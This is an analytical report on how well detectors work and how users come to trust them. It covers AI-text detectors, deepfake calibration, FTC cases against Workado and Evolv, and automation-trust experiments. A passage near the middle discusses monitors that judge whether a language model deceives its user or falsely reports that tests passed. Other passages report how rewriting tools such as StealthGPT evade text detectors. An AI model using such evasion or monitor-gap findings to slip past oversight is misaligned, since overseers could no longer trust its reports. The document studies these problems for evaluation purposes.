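A teacher usually has other evidence besides the flag. Each piece multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, as long as it is independent of the flag given who wrote the essay. If a student can't explain her essay's argument, and this is five times as common among students who used AI as among those who didn't, then at a base rate of 1% it would raise the probability that she used AI from 48% after the flag to 82%.

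Bassett and colleagues list the evidence that universities commonly add to a flag, including typical AI phrases, a second detector, a change from the student's earlier style, missing drafts and confessions under pressure. They claim that no combination of these can reach "more likely than not". That can't be right as a general claim, because enough items together will make AI use more likely than not if each is even somewhat more common among students who used AI and they don't all mislead in the same cases. Elsewhere they accept that being unable to speak about one's own work is strong evidence, though they also insist on a student's right to silence once an investigation has begun.

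Their objections to particular pieces of evidence are stronger. A detector probably responds to the same formulaic phrasing that a teacher notices afterwards, so treating the phrasing as fresh evidence counts it twice. A teacher who has seen the flag also looks for such features, and she might find them just as often in unflagged essays if she looked there. Some innocent students confess because they see no way to win, so a confession is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, but it still counts for something.

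Bassett and colleagues compare agreement between detection tools to a consensus of phrenologists. How well the comparison fits depends on how often the tools mistake the same human texts for AI. Suppose a second tool has the same overall error rates as the first, but also flags half of the human essays that the first one flagged by mistake. For an essay the first tool has already flagged, a second flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, instead of 90. At a base rate of 1%, the probability that an essay flagged by both tools is AI-written is 62%, compared with 99% if the tools were independent.

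There is little data on how often two detectors wrongly flag the same human text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first 500 human, so the tools clearly don't just duplicate each other. But nobody had established who wrote the articles, so the comparison doesn't show how often both tools make this mistake.

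Bassett and colleagues also reject asking a language model whether a text is AI-written, arguing that models can't recognise such text, but the best models now can. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models one document at a time with a simple prompt. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for the best model of late 2026. A teacher who asks such a model is in effect using a second detector, and she still needs to know whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

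### What independent tests found

The poor reputation of AI-text detectors comes largely from tests in 2023 and 2024, which Mount Royal University's advisory summarises. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested fourteen tools, none of which reached 80% accuracy. Walters tested sixteen and found false positive rates from 0% to 31%. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports the best-known result. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and the detectors flagged 61.3% of them on average. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. The same tools flagged almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more regular sentences. When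 the researchers rewrote the essays with a wider vocabulary, the detectors misclassified far fewer.

The best commercial tools have done much better in tests since 2025. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models write matching ones. The two University of Chicago researchers declared no financial interest in the result. With the threshold at 0.5, the three commercial tools flagged few or none of the human passages: Pangram flagged none, Originality.ai about 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. An older open-source detector flagged 95%. Pangram missed 1% to 3% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them.

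Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established writers, all from before 2022. *Synthetic Sources?*, a 2026 study, reports a smaller check with 200 human texts from a public benchmark. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, used by far the largest set, 9,687 English documents. They left out documents whose human authorship they could not trust, such as old web pages with AI-written summaries added later. The table shows how many human texts the tools flagged.

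| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 documents | 0 | not tested | not tested |

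If a tool makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This upper limit is 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages, and somewhat higher in practice because five passages by the same writer aren't independent. It is 0.03% for the 9,687 documents. The difference is important when the target is rare. With a detection rate of 90% and a base rate of 0.1%, a flag is correct 13% of the time if the false positive rate is 0.6%, and 75% of the time if it is 0.03%.

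Some recent results are less favourable. Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities*, a news report on an analysis in Nature, mentions a 2025 study in which GPTZero flagged about 16% of human essays. The report doesn't explain the difference from the better results, which could come from the version of the tool, the essays or the treatment of mixed verdicts. Of the favourable tests, only the one on admissions essays used writing by ordinary applicants to a course, so a university should probably give that test more weight than the results for novelists and journalists.

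The tools catch less AI text when someone has tried to disguise it. When Epoch AI showed language models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing. They caught nearly everything written from plain prompts. Jabarian and Imas passed AI text through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught most of it. Such misses make the absence of a flag less reliable, but have less effect on the reliability of a flag. If evasion cuts the detection rate from 90% to 45% at a base rate of 10%, the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written falls only from 91% to 83%, but the tool now misses more than half of the AI-written essays.

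### Why error rates change in use

A tool's error rate depends partly on the cases used to test it, so the same tool may have a different error rate on other cases.

New generators are an obvious cause of lower accuracy. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025), Kose, Rhodes and colleagues trained deepfake detectors on real videos and four kinds of face manipulation, then tested them on a fifth. A general image classifier scored 94% on one face-swapping method when it had trained on that method, but 18% when it had not. A detector that looks for signs of blood flow in the face dropped less, from 96% to 83%. These were older face manipulations, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's deepfakes, but users of any detector face the same problem whenever a new generator appears. CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, points out that makers also adjust their language models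 between releases, often within a single semester.

Edited text raises a different problem, because people disagree about what counts as an error. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on abstracts of academic papers that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the edited versions and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Most of these flags are false positives if the rules let students polish their prose with AI, but they are correct if the rules forbid it, so a university can't work out its false positive rate until it has specified what it forbids. Desai and colleagues had the same problem. One of their benchmarks counts a text as AI prose after an edit to about 2% of its words, while Pangram does so only after heavier editing, so they did not score Pangram on such texts.

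Short texts give a detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false positive rate on passages under 50 words was still low, mostly zero and reaching 2.5% for restaurant reviews. Originality.ai refused to score some of these passages, which is sensible if it can't judge them. Free tools can be much worse. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 25.5% of human passages overall. At that rate, if 5% of texts were machine-written, at most 17% of its flags would be correct, even if it caught every machine-written text. On 50-word excerpts, its false positive rate rose to 87.6%. Another detector flagged 81.4% of human passages and tended to give human text higher scores than machine text. These tools were trained on English, but institutions without a Kazakh detector may have nothing else to use.

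Liang and colleagues raised the concern that detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others, such as non-native English writers. Isley and colleagues looked for a higher false positive rate among international applicants and those who took an English test, and found none. This suggests that the best tools have largely overcome the problem, at least for applicants who write English well enough to apply to a competitive programme. The problem may remain for weaker writers and other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) studies one such group, but its experiment used a detector from 2019, so it reveals little about current tools.

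An overall false positive rate can hide a large difference between groups of students. Suppose a detector flags 1% of human-written essays overall, but 6% of those by one tenth of the students and about 0.4% of those by the rest. If 5% of the essays in each group are machine-written and the detector catches 90% of them, the probability that a flagged essay is machine-written is 91% for most students and 44% for the smaller group. A teacher who knows only the overall rate would use 83% for everyone.

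### Scores that work as probabilities

None of these calculations uses the score behind a flag. If the score is calibrated, the user can read it as the probability that the case contains the target. For example, nine in ten cases that score 0.9 contain it.

Checking calibration requires cases with known answers. Suppose a detector scored 1,000 videos whose origin a newsroom later established. It gave 200 of them a score of 0.9 and 800 a score of 0.1. If 120 of the 200 were fake, the observed frequency was 0.6, so the score was 0.3 too high. If 80 of the 800 were fake, the lower score was correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases, which here is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06. The newsroom can then correct the scores with a calibrator, a function that converts each raw score to the observed frequency, so that 0.9 becomes 0.6.

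*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) examines when such a correction can be trusted. It proposes a score that pairs a deepfake detector's calibrated output with a warning signal for unfamiliar material. Biswas tested three detectors on many generators and measured how well each ranked fakes above real images. Raw scores were less well calibrated where the ranking was poor (correlations between −0.95 and −0.98). A calibrator fitted to labelled examples from the same generator repaired every detector's scores, leaving errors of at most 0.06. But a calibrator fitted to familiar fakes failed most on new generators whose images the detector could hardly recognise as fake. Nobody has labelled examples from a generator that has just appeared, so calibration is least reliable for the generators where users need it most.

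Calibrating a detector's scores guards against misplaced confidence, even when the detector is close to guessing, but does not make it any better at telling cases apart. For example, if 10% of cases contain the target, a tool that gives every case a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, yet the user cannot tell from the scores which cases are more likely to contain it.

The warning signal in Biswas's system needs no labels. It measures how uncertain the detector's outputs are across a batch of images, and it distinguished generators with high calibration error from the others almost perfectly. It could be useful to a platform that receives many fakes from one source, but less useful to a journalist with a single video. The work is a single-author preprint that corrects an earlier version, which reported that calibration stayed poor even with labels. Biswas traced that result to how a standard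 error measure handles tied scores.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a test set in which half of the videos are fake. The odds before testing were even, so the score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If only 1% of the videos that reach the newsroom are fake, the odds become 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the probability that a video with this score is fake is 8%. A maker who calls a score calibrated should therefore state the base rate in the test data, and a buyer with a different base rate has to convert the score.

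### When the truth is in doubt

Every quantity in this section comes from cases where the true answer is known, which is becoming harder to establish for new texts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that the commercial tools Pangram and GPTZero flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 14.9% and 8.9%, respectively, of published abstracts from 2023 to 2025. The paper does not count these as false positives, because scientists may have used AI to write them. Desai and colleagues faced the same problem when a language model flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human.

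With student essays, at least, someone can observe whether the student wrote the text. A university could ask volunteers to write essays under supervision and run the detector on them. If the tool flagged none of 300 essays by different students, the false positive rate on such writing would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Supervised essays may differ from coursework, but they would answer the objection that all the test material predates ChatGPT.

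Some tools examine a language model's output, or the activity inside the model, and report whether the model is deceiving its user. Their flags are harder to assess because deception is hard to define for a model. A false statement is easy to find, but it may be an ordinary mistake. In people, deception involves believing one thing and trying to make someone else believe another, and it is unclear when a language model can be said to do this. Two careful researchers could read the same output and disagree about whether it is deceptive, even if neither has missed a fact.

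Researchers can create labelled examples by instructing a model to lie. But following such an instruction may be closer to acting than to real deception, and a detector that does well on these examples may only have learned to recognise the instruction. Researchers can also set up a situation in which deception would help the model complete a task, and then label what it does. The test is then only as reliable as the labels. If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect detector will score 90%, and one that makes the same mistakes as the labellers will score 100%.

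Isley and colleagues' method for estimating false positives can't be used here either, because there is no date before which all of a model's statements were certainly honest. The closest substitute is to run the detector on routine tasks where deception seems very unlikely and treat the share it flags as an estimate of the false positive rate. That estimate may not hold in the unusual situations where people worry about deception.

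A detector of false reports is easier to test than a detector of deception, because developers do not need to establish what the model believed. If a model reports that it ran a program and all the tests passed, developers can check the computer's log to see whether that happened. They can then measure how often the detector flags false reports of this kind and how often it flags true ones. These rates would show how strongly a flag indicates a false report, but not how strongly it indicates deception.

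## What overconfident accuracy claims do to trust

Few buyers of a detector measure its error rates on their own cases. Most start from the maker's figures, which Jabarian and Imas say are hard to verify because the data and methods are proprietary. An inflated figure can make people trust a tool too much. It can also lead them to give up on a tool that would still have helped them, when they see mistakes they had no reason to expect.

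### Workado

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company that sold tools for writing marketing copy. Its AI Content Detector coloured each sentence red, orange or green according to how machine-like it read. Until June 2024, Workado advertised that the detector was 98% accurate, or 98.3% in some places, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The company also claimed to have trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

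According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and used no text from Bard, Claude or GPT-4. They also published test results for several kinds of material, but Workado advertised only the result for academic text.

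| Material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any text, as advertised | Accuracy | 98.3% |
| Non-academic text, human and AI-written | Accuracy (best result) | 74.5% |
| Non-academic text, AI-written only | Detection rate | 53.2% |

Workado settled, so no court examined these allegations. But the test results were public and showed that the advertised figure did not apply to marketing copy.

The FTC's publicity introduced a new confusion. In its press release, the FTC gave the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official said that it "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. A coin toss would catch about as many, but it would also flag half of all human-written texts. If the 74.5% and 53.2% figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model flagged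 only about 4% of the human ones. A flag from the model would then multiply the odds that a text is AI-written by about 13, while a coin toss would leave them unchanged. The comparison with a coin is fairer for customers who wanted to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy, since the model missed nearly half of the AI-written texts.

### How a true figure misleads

The 98% figure was roughly true of one test. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, by the students Sivesind and Winje, reports an accuracy of 98.2% for this model on research abstracts. The paper labels the result "in-domain", meaning that the test material was of the same kind as the training material, but Workado's advertisements left out that label.

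Even a journal that received only abstracts of this kind could have misunderstood the figure. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a tool gets right, so it combines two kinds of error and depends on the mix of cases in the test. Sivesind and Winje also report that the model caught 99.7% of the ChatGPT abstracts and that 96.8% of its flags were correct. With equal numbers of ChatGPT and human abstracts, this means that it flagged about 3.3% of the human ones. Suppose that a journal receives 1,000 abstracts and that ChatGPT wrote 50 of them. The model would flag all 50, along with about 31 of the 950 human abstracts, so only 62% of its flags would be correct. Its accuracy would still be 97%, but a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on the same abstracts.

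The choice of test material matters just as much, because a seller could truthfully quote different scores for the same model. Sivesind and Winje trained another version of the model on a mixture of Wikipedia introductions and research abstracts. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.997 on the Wikipedia texts and 0.829 on the abstracts.

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, argue that accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor measure when a false positive can do serious harm. They make the same objection to AUC, another common measure. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human one. It takes account of every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all human writing. In their comparisons,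 AUC was often unrelated to how much machine text a detector caught when its false positive rate was kept below 1%. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false positive rate at the threshold the tool will use.

### Evolv

The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies shows that a seller can face legal action when its promises hold only at different detection thresholds. Evolv makes Express, a walk-through scanner that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to assess the size, shape and composition of what people carry. More than 800 American schools had these scanners when the FTC announced the case in November 2024. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

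In October 2022, scanners at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Harmless items such as laptops, binders and water bottles set off the scanners in schools. In 2023, Evolv introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, but told customers that it would still miss some and cause more false alarms, and that schools might need extra staff.

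Ferguson (2024), one of the five commissioners, summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* the allegation that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and that higher settings could make detection more reliable but raised false positives to as much as 50%. A salesperson could therefore have had some grounds for praising its detection or its convenience, but not for promising both at once. Suppose that 1,000 pupils walk through at a setting with a 50% false positive rate, and one of them has a weapon. Even if the scanner never missed a weapon, it would flag about 500 pupils without one, and only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

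Evolv also said that a "fully independent third party", the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, had validated its claims. Ferguson recounts the allegation that Evolv helped to design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv had released a 25-page report on the test and withheld a 52-page version, which became public through a mistaken response to a public records request. According to the longer version, Express detected most guns but only 58% of knives.

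Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company disputes the allegations and stresses that the FTC did not challenge the technology's "fundamental effectiveness". The test results are compatible with that statement, since a scanner that finds most guns and 58% of knives can be worth having even though it doesn't find all weapons.

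### Binoculars

Accuracy claims can be exaggerated even when nobody is selling the detector. Hans and colleagues, who are university researchers, published a free AI-text detector called Binoculars. Older detectors used a language model to measure how unpredictable a text's words were, on the theory that machines write more predictably than people. But if someone asks for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, even a machine's answer contains unpredictable words. Binoculars therefore divides the text's unpredictability by the level expected from a machine writing in the same context, which it estimates with a second, closely related model. It flags the text if the ratio is low.

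In the paper's headline result, Binoculars caught more than 90% of machine-written samples at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The researchers had fixed that rate in advance and measured detection at the corresponding threshold, so the same threshold might produce a different rate on other texts. In another of the paper's tests, Binoculars was right about 99.67% of original essays by people learning English. Since people had written all of these essays, it must have flagged about one in 300 of them, or 33 times the headline false positive rate. It also flagged three of eleven famous texts, including the US Constitution, because language models have largely memorised them.

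Hans and colleagues were fairly careful. They called their analysis "only a first step" towards deployment and did not promise that the detector would work against people who try to fool it. The notes accompanying their code (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024, *Binoculars*) describe it as an academic implementation, not a consumer product, and strongly caution against using any detector without human supervision. However, the 90% and 0.01% figures are in the paper's abstract, while the warnings are at the end of the paper and in the notes.

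Much of the press focused on the numbers. The Decoder's *Binoculars is the most powerful AI text detector* repeated the team's claim that the tool outperformed commercial products. Business Insider's headline was that it might have solved the problem of false positives in student writing, though it attributed this to the researchers. Freethink's *New AI detection tool measures how “surprising” word choices are* reported that the team was "conflicted" about use in schools, but it also explained the 0.01% as meaning that only one in every 10,000 flagged samples was written by a person. The figure is the share of human-written samples that are wrongly flagged. With a 90% detection rate, Freethink's version would be true only if more than half of all samples were machine-written. If 1% were, about one flag in 92 would be false.

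Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, then tested Binoculars on a public collection of 990,000 human texts and 340,000 machine-written ones. The tool caught 43% of the machine texts and flagged 0.7% of the human texts. When Mozilla told Hans about these results, he suggested that many of the machine texts came from older models, that the method worked best on passages of about 1,000 characters, and that some texts might not be in English. The age of the models can't explain the false positives, and a casual look at the data suggested it was all in English. Mozilla then cut the texts to the recommended length, which reduced the false positive rate to 0.4% and left the detection rate about the same.

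The table shows how much these differences affect the value of a flag.

| Error rates | Value of a flag if 1% of texts are machine-written | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: 90% detected, 0.01% false positives | 99% | 99.9% |
| Mozilla, all lengths: 43% and 0.7% | 38% | 87% |
| Mozilla, recommended length: 43% and 0.4% | 52% | 92% |

A teacher who relied on the headline figures would think a flag was almost conclusive at either base rate. By Mozilla's figures, she would be wrong, especially in a class where few students use AI.

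Mozilla also went further than its evidence when it inferred, from a test of one detector, that AI-generated text is "just not different enough" from human text for anyone to tell them apart consistently. The best commercial tools have since done much better than that implies. Chicago Booth, reporting on Jabarian and Imas's audit, quotes their finding that Pangram was the only detector to stay within a strict error limit with all four language models they tested. Because a strong claim for a detector can be correct, a buyer can't discount every impressive number by the same amount.

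### Misplaced trust

A buyer who has read that a detector is 98% accurate probably starts with a lot of faith in it, like the operators in Muir and Moray's experiments who had read a description of the automation. But the buyer's information comes from someone who wants to make a sale.

Claims can also counteract people's own experience, as the reassuring rumour about false alarms did in the experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller. The experiment measured response times in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how long such an effect would last in a school or an office. But if a rumour can offset some bad experience, a precise percentage from an apparently expert company may do so too.

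Sales material sometimes excused errors in advance. Workado boasted on its website that its detector was so good that it would even flag human writing if it sounded robotic. By this reasoning, a copywriter whose own sentence was marked red had written it badly. Anyone who accepts this explanation can keep trusting the tool however many false positives they see. Workado also presented its score as the overall probability that a human had written the text, although its evidence did not show that the score was calibrated on marketing copy. Users therefore saw the exaggerated claim again with every text they checked.

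Most school officials can't test a weapon scanner properly, so they have good reason to rely on someone who can. If Evolv helped to edit the report on its allegedly independent test, officials who relied on it were misinformed despite being careful. That seems worse than a plain boast from the company, which they might have discounted.

Misplaced trust in a detection tool changes how people treat the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose one visitor in 2,000 to a venue carries a knife, and the venue's scanner is advertised as detecting every knife. A manager who believes this won't consider searching unflagged visitors, since the searches would be a waste of time. But if the scanner detects only 58% of knives, about one unflagged visitor in 4,800 still has one. Occasional searches are then worthwhile if finding a knife is worth more than the effort of 4,800 searches, which it may well be.

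### Eroded trust

An inflated claim also makes ordinary errors look like evidence that something is wrong with the tool. Suppose a maker states that 99% of its tool's flags are correct, but for one teacher's essays the true figure is 75%. She investigates ten flags and finds two false. That result is about 68 times as likely if 75% of flags are correct as if 99% are, so she has good reason to reject the maker's figure. If the maker had told her that a quarter of flags were false, two errors in ten would have been slightly fewer than she expected.

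After this, she ought to lower her estimate to about 80% and keep using the tool to decide which essays to discuss with students, but she may well stop using it. Lee and See's point that people tolerate faults they already know about suggests why. An exaggerated claim keeps users from knowing about the faults in advance, so each error surprises them. Applying this point to advertising is an inference, because the experiments behind it concerned faults in machines, not claims about them.

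It is also rational for her to distrust the tool more than its errors alone would justify. One of the maker's claims was false, so she has less reason to believe its other figures, such as the detection rate or the results for short texts. Her ten cases are too few to replace those figures. She therefore doesn't know how well the tool performs, and might understandably decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

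The tool she abandons may be a useful one. On the assumptions above, a flag from Workado's detector raised the odds of AI authorship thirteenfold on ordinary text. According to a report that Mozilla quotes, OpenAI's detector caught 26% of AI-written texts and flagged 9% of human-written ones, so a flag raised the odds only about threefold. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023, citing its low accuracy. The two detectors faced different tests, so these figures don't rank them, but exaggerated advertising doesn't prove that a product is worse than its more modestly described rivals.

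Overconfident claims can also reduce trust in other makers. The FTC argued that misleading claims like Workado's make it harder for legitimate companies to reach customers. This fits Lee and See's observation that people often judge a system by the category it belongs to. Someone who has been disappointed by one AI-text detector may refuse to consider another, even if it does well in independent tests.

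### When users learn the truth

Which of these effects occurs depends largely on whether users find out if the tool was right. In the trust equation given earlier, a maker's claim sets the starting point, and trust then moves gradually towards the system's capability. Suppose the claim puts a user's trust at 0.98, the tool's capability is 0.75, and the time constant is 20 cases whose truth she learns. Her trust would fall to about 0.83 after 20 such cases and 0.78 after 40. If she never learns the truth about any case, it stays at 0.98.

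In this equation, trust never falls below capability, so an exaggerated claim does no harm beyond the delay. To describe eroded trust, the equation would need an extra penalty for surprising errors. It would then predict that trust stays too high without feedback but falls with it, possibly too far.

Feedback rarely covers all of a tool's errors, though. People in different jobs learn about different mistakes:

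| User | Learns that a flag was false | Learns that the tool missed a target |
|---|---|---|
| School guard with a weapon scanner | Within minutes, by searching the bag | Only if the weapon turns up later |
| Bank clerk with fraud screening | Often, when the customer complains | Often, when the customer reports a loss |
| Radiologist with a mammography aid | After further tests | Perhaps months or years later |
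| Teacher with an AI-text detector | Seldom, unless the student can prove authorship | Hardly ever |

The bank clerk is in the best position to correct an exaggerated claim, because customers have a reason to report both misses and false alarms. The guard can correct only the claim about false alarms. If a school has 1,000 pupils, is open 180 days a year, and someone brings a knife once in every 10,000 entries, 18 knives come in each year. A scanner that detects 58% of them misses about eight, and the guards may never hear of any of those. If the scanner's false alarm rate is 50%, the guards also make about 500 needless searches every day. They will soon stop believing the claim about false alarms, but they have little reason to doubt the claim that the scanner finds every weapon.

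Guards in this position can distrust the scanner's alarms and still trust it too much when it stays silent, and both attitudes are dangerous. Guards may search flagged pupils carelessly because nearly all alarms are false, and leave unflagged pupils alone because nothing has ever gone wrong. At the school where the scanners missed a knife, the stabbing gave officials the feedback they had lacked, and they responded by accepting many more false alarms.

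A teacher gets so little reliable feedback on a detector that her trust in it is likely to stay close to the level set by the maker's claim. The feedback she does get may even raise her trust. Suppose a detector flags 20 essays, of which 12 are AI-written and 8 are not. Six of the 12 students who used AI confess. One innocent student also confesses, and another proves with saved drafts that he wrote his essay. The other 12 students deny using AI but have no proof. If the teacher counts only the eight settled cases, the detector seems to have been right in seven of them, or 88%, when it was right in only 12 of all 20, or 60%.

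Where people check flags, a gross exaggeration of accuracy is easier to detect than a moderate one. If a maker claims that 99% of flags are correct and the true share is 60%, a teacher who could fully investigate ten flags would almost certainly find an error. If the true share is 95%, she has a 60% chance of finding none, and might use the tool for years before noticing a difference. The moderate exaggeration still matters, because five times as many flagged students are innocent as the maker claims.

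Knowing whether a text is AI-written corrects a user's trust in a detector only if the user tests the detector against that knowledge. Workado's customers knew whether they had written or generated a text, so they could have discovered the detector's errors. But many of them wanted their AI-written copy to pass as human, and when the detector marked it as human-written, they could take the mistake as a sign that the copy was good.

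Where users can't run such a test, they depend on evidence others have collected. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) explains the terms of the settlement, which cover any Workado product for detecting AI-made text, images or video. Before the company claims that such a product works well, it must have enough evidence, and the evidence must be sound and recent enough to support the claim. It must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. The FTC has since finalized the order. It binds only Workado, but a university can ask any maker for the same kind of evidence before buying a detector, and check whether it comes from essays like its students' own.

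## Telling users what the tool cannot do

A university with good evidence about a detector still has to pass that evidence on to the teachers who will see the flags, and a true warning may not help them. In experiments, some true information about a tool's weaknesses made people trust the tool more, whether or not that trust was warranted. Other information made people's trust better placed but did not improve their decisions.

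### Why the aid might err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, described three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army post, and said whether they contained a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy and reliable at first, but distrusted it after seeing it make errors, even if it was in fact reliable. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this distrust and led participants to trust and rely on the aid more, including when that trust was unwarranted.

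Users lose less trust in a tool over a mistake that has been explained to them, because they see it as a known weakness. This is reasonable if the tool is good, but an explanation without an error rate fits a bad tool equally well. Suppose a university tells teachers that its detector sometimes flags formulaic student writing. A teacher who finds that a flagged lab report was the student's own work will accept that explanation whether one flag in 20 is false or one in two. If the university had also told her that one flag in 20 is false, five false flags out of ten would have alarmed her, because at that rate this would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

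An explanation is more useful if people can tell when it applies. In another invented case, suppose an aid reports soldiers on 100 slides and sometimes mistakes shadows for people. Twenty of the slides have strong shadows, and the aid is wrong on ten of those and on four of the other 80. An observer who knows about the shadows can find ten of the 14 errors by rechecking 20 slides. An observer who knows only that "natural shapes" can confuse the aid can't tell which of the 100 slides to recheck.

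The studies used students who had nothing at stake outside the laboratory, and Dzindolet and colleagues called for more reliable trust questionnaires. The studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a school or newsroom.

### Overall reliability and confidence in each case

Lee and See's advice to tell users how well automation performs rests partly on *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance* (Wickens, Gempler and Morphew, 2000). Pilots in a simulator had to avoid another aircraft, using a display that predicted where both planes were going. In the second of two experiments, the prediction was occasionally wrong, and the pilots knew how unreliable it was. They divided their attention fairly well between the prediction and the raw data on the aircraft, but wrong predictions still made them perform somewhat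 worse, especially when the display forecast a more complicated conflict than usual. Knowing the overall reliability helped them decide how much to look at the prediction, but it didn't let them identify which predictions were wrong. They also had the raw data to check, whereas a teacher with a flagged essay usually has nothing comparable.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its continually updated confidence in the current case. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response if it didn't work. This is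 good evidence that case-by-case confidence can improve decisions as well as trust. However, a pilot can soon feel whether a response to icing is working, while a teacher who acts on a flag gets no such signal.

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) tested an aid closer to a detection tool. In the study, 41 students saw simulated radar images for one second each and were asked whether an enemy target was present. The aid then displayed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that one was, or gave no advice. These confidence levels were accurate, so 18 of every 24 images rated 75% contained a target. On clear images, students reported a target for an average of 18.4 of 24 images at 75% confidence, 12.5 at 50% and 8.2 at 25%.

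Spain and Bliss also found what they regarded as a drawback. At 75% confidence, students reported a target in 63% of the clear images that had none, compared with 26% at 25% confidence and 36% without advice. Spain and Bliss likened this to automation bias, which seems too harsh, because someone who knows that a target is probably present should need less evidence to report one. Only six of the 24 images at 75% lacked a target, against 18 at 25%, so the students made about four false reports at 75% and about five at 25%. Counting misses as well, they made about seven errors at 75%, but would have made only six if they had reported a target every time. Still, if baggage screeners behave like these students, an innocent traveller whose bag gets a high score is more likely to be falsely accused, even though the screeners make fewer mistakes overall.

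The description of the aid also mattered. Half of the students read that the aid was highly advanced and half that it was obsolete, but both groups saw the same confidence scores. On blurred images with 75% confidence, the first group reported a target 20.3 times out of 24 and the second 17.8 times. Users can therefore respond differently to a correct score depending on how the tool is described.

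### Better trust without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores can improve trust without improving decisions. The researchers asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, participants made 40 predictions and then chose between their own answer and a model's. They received a small payment for each correct final answer. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, a number the researchers had checked for accuracy.

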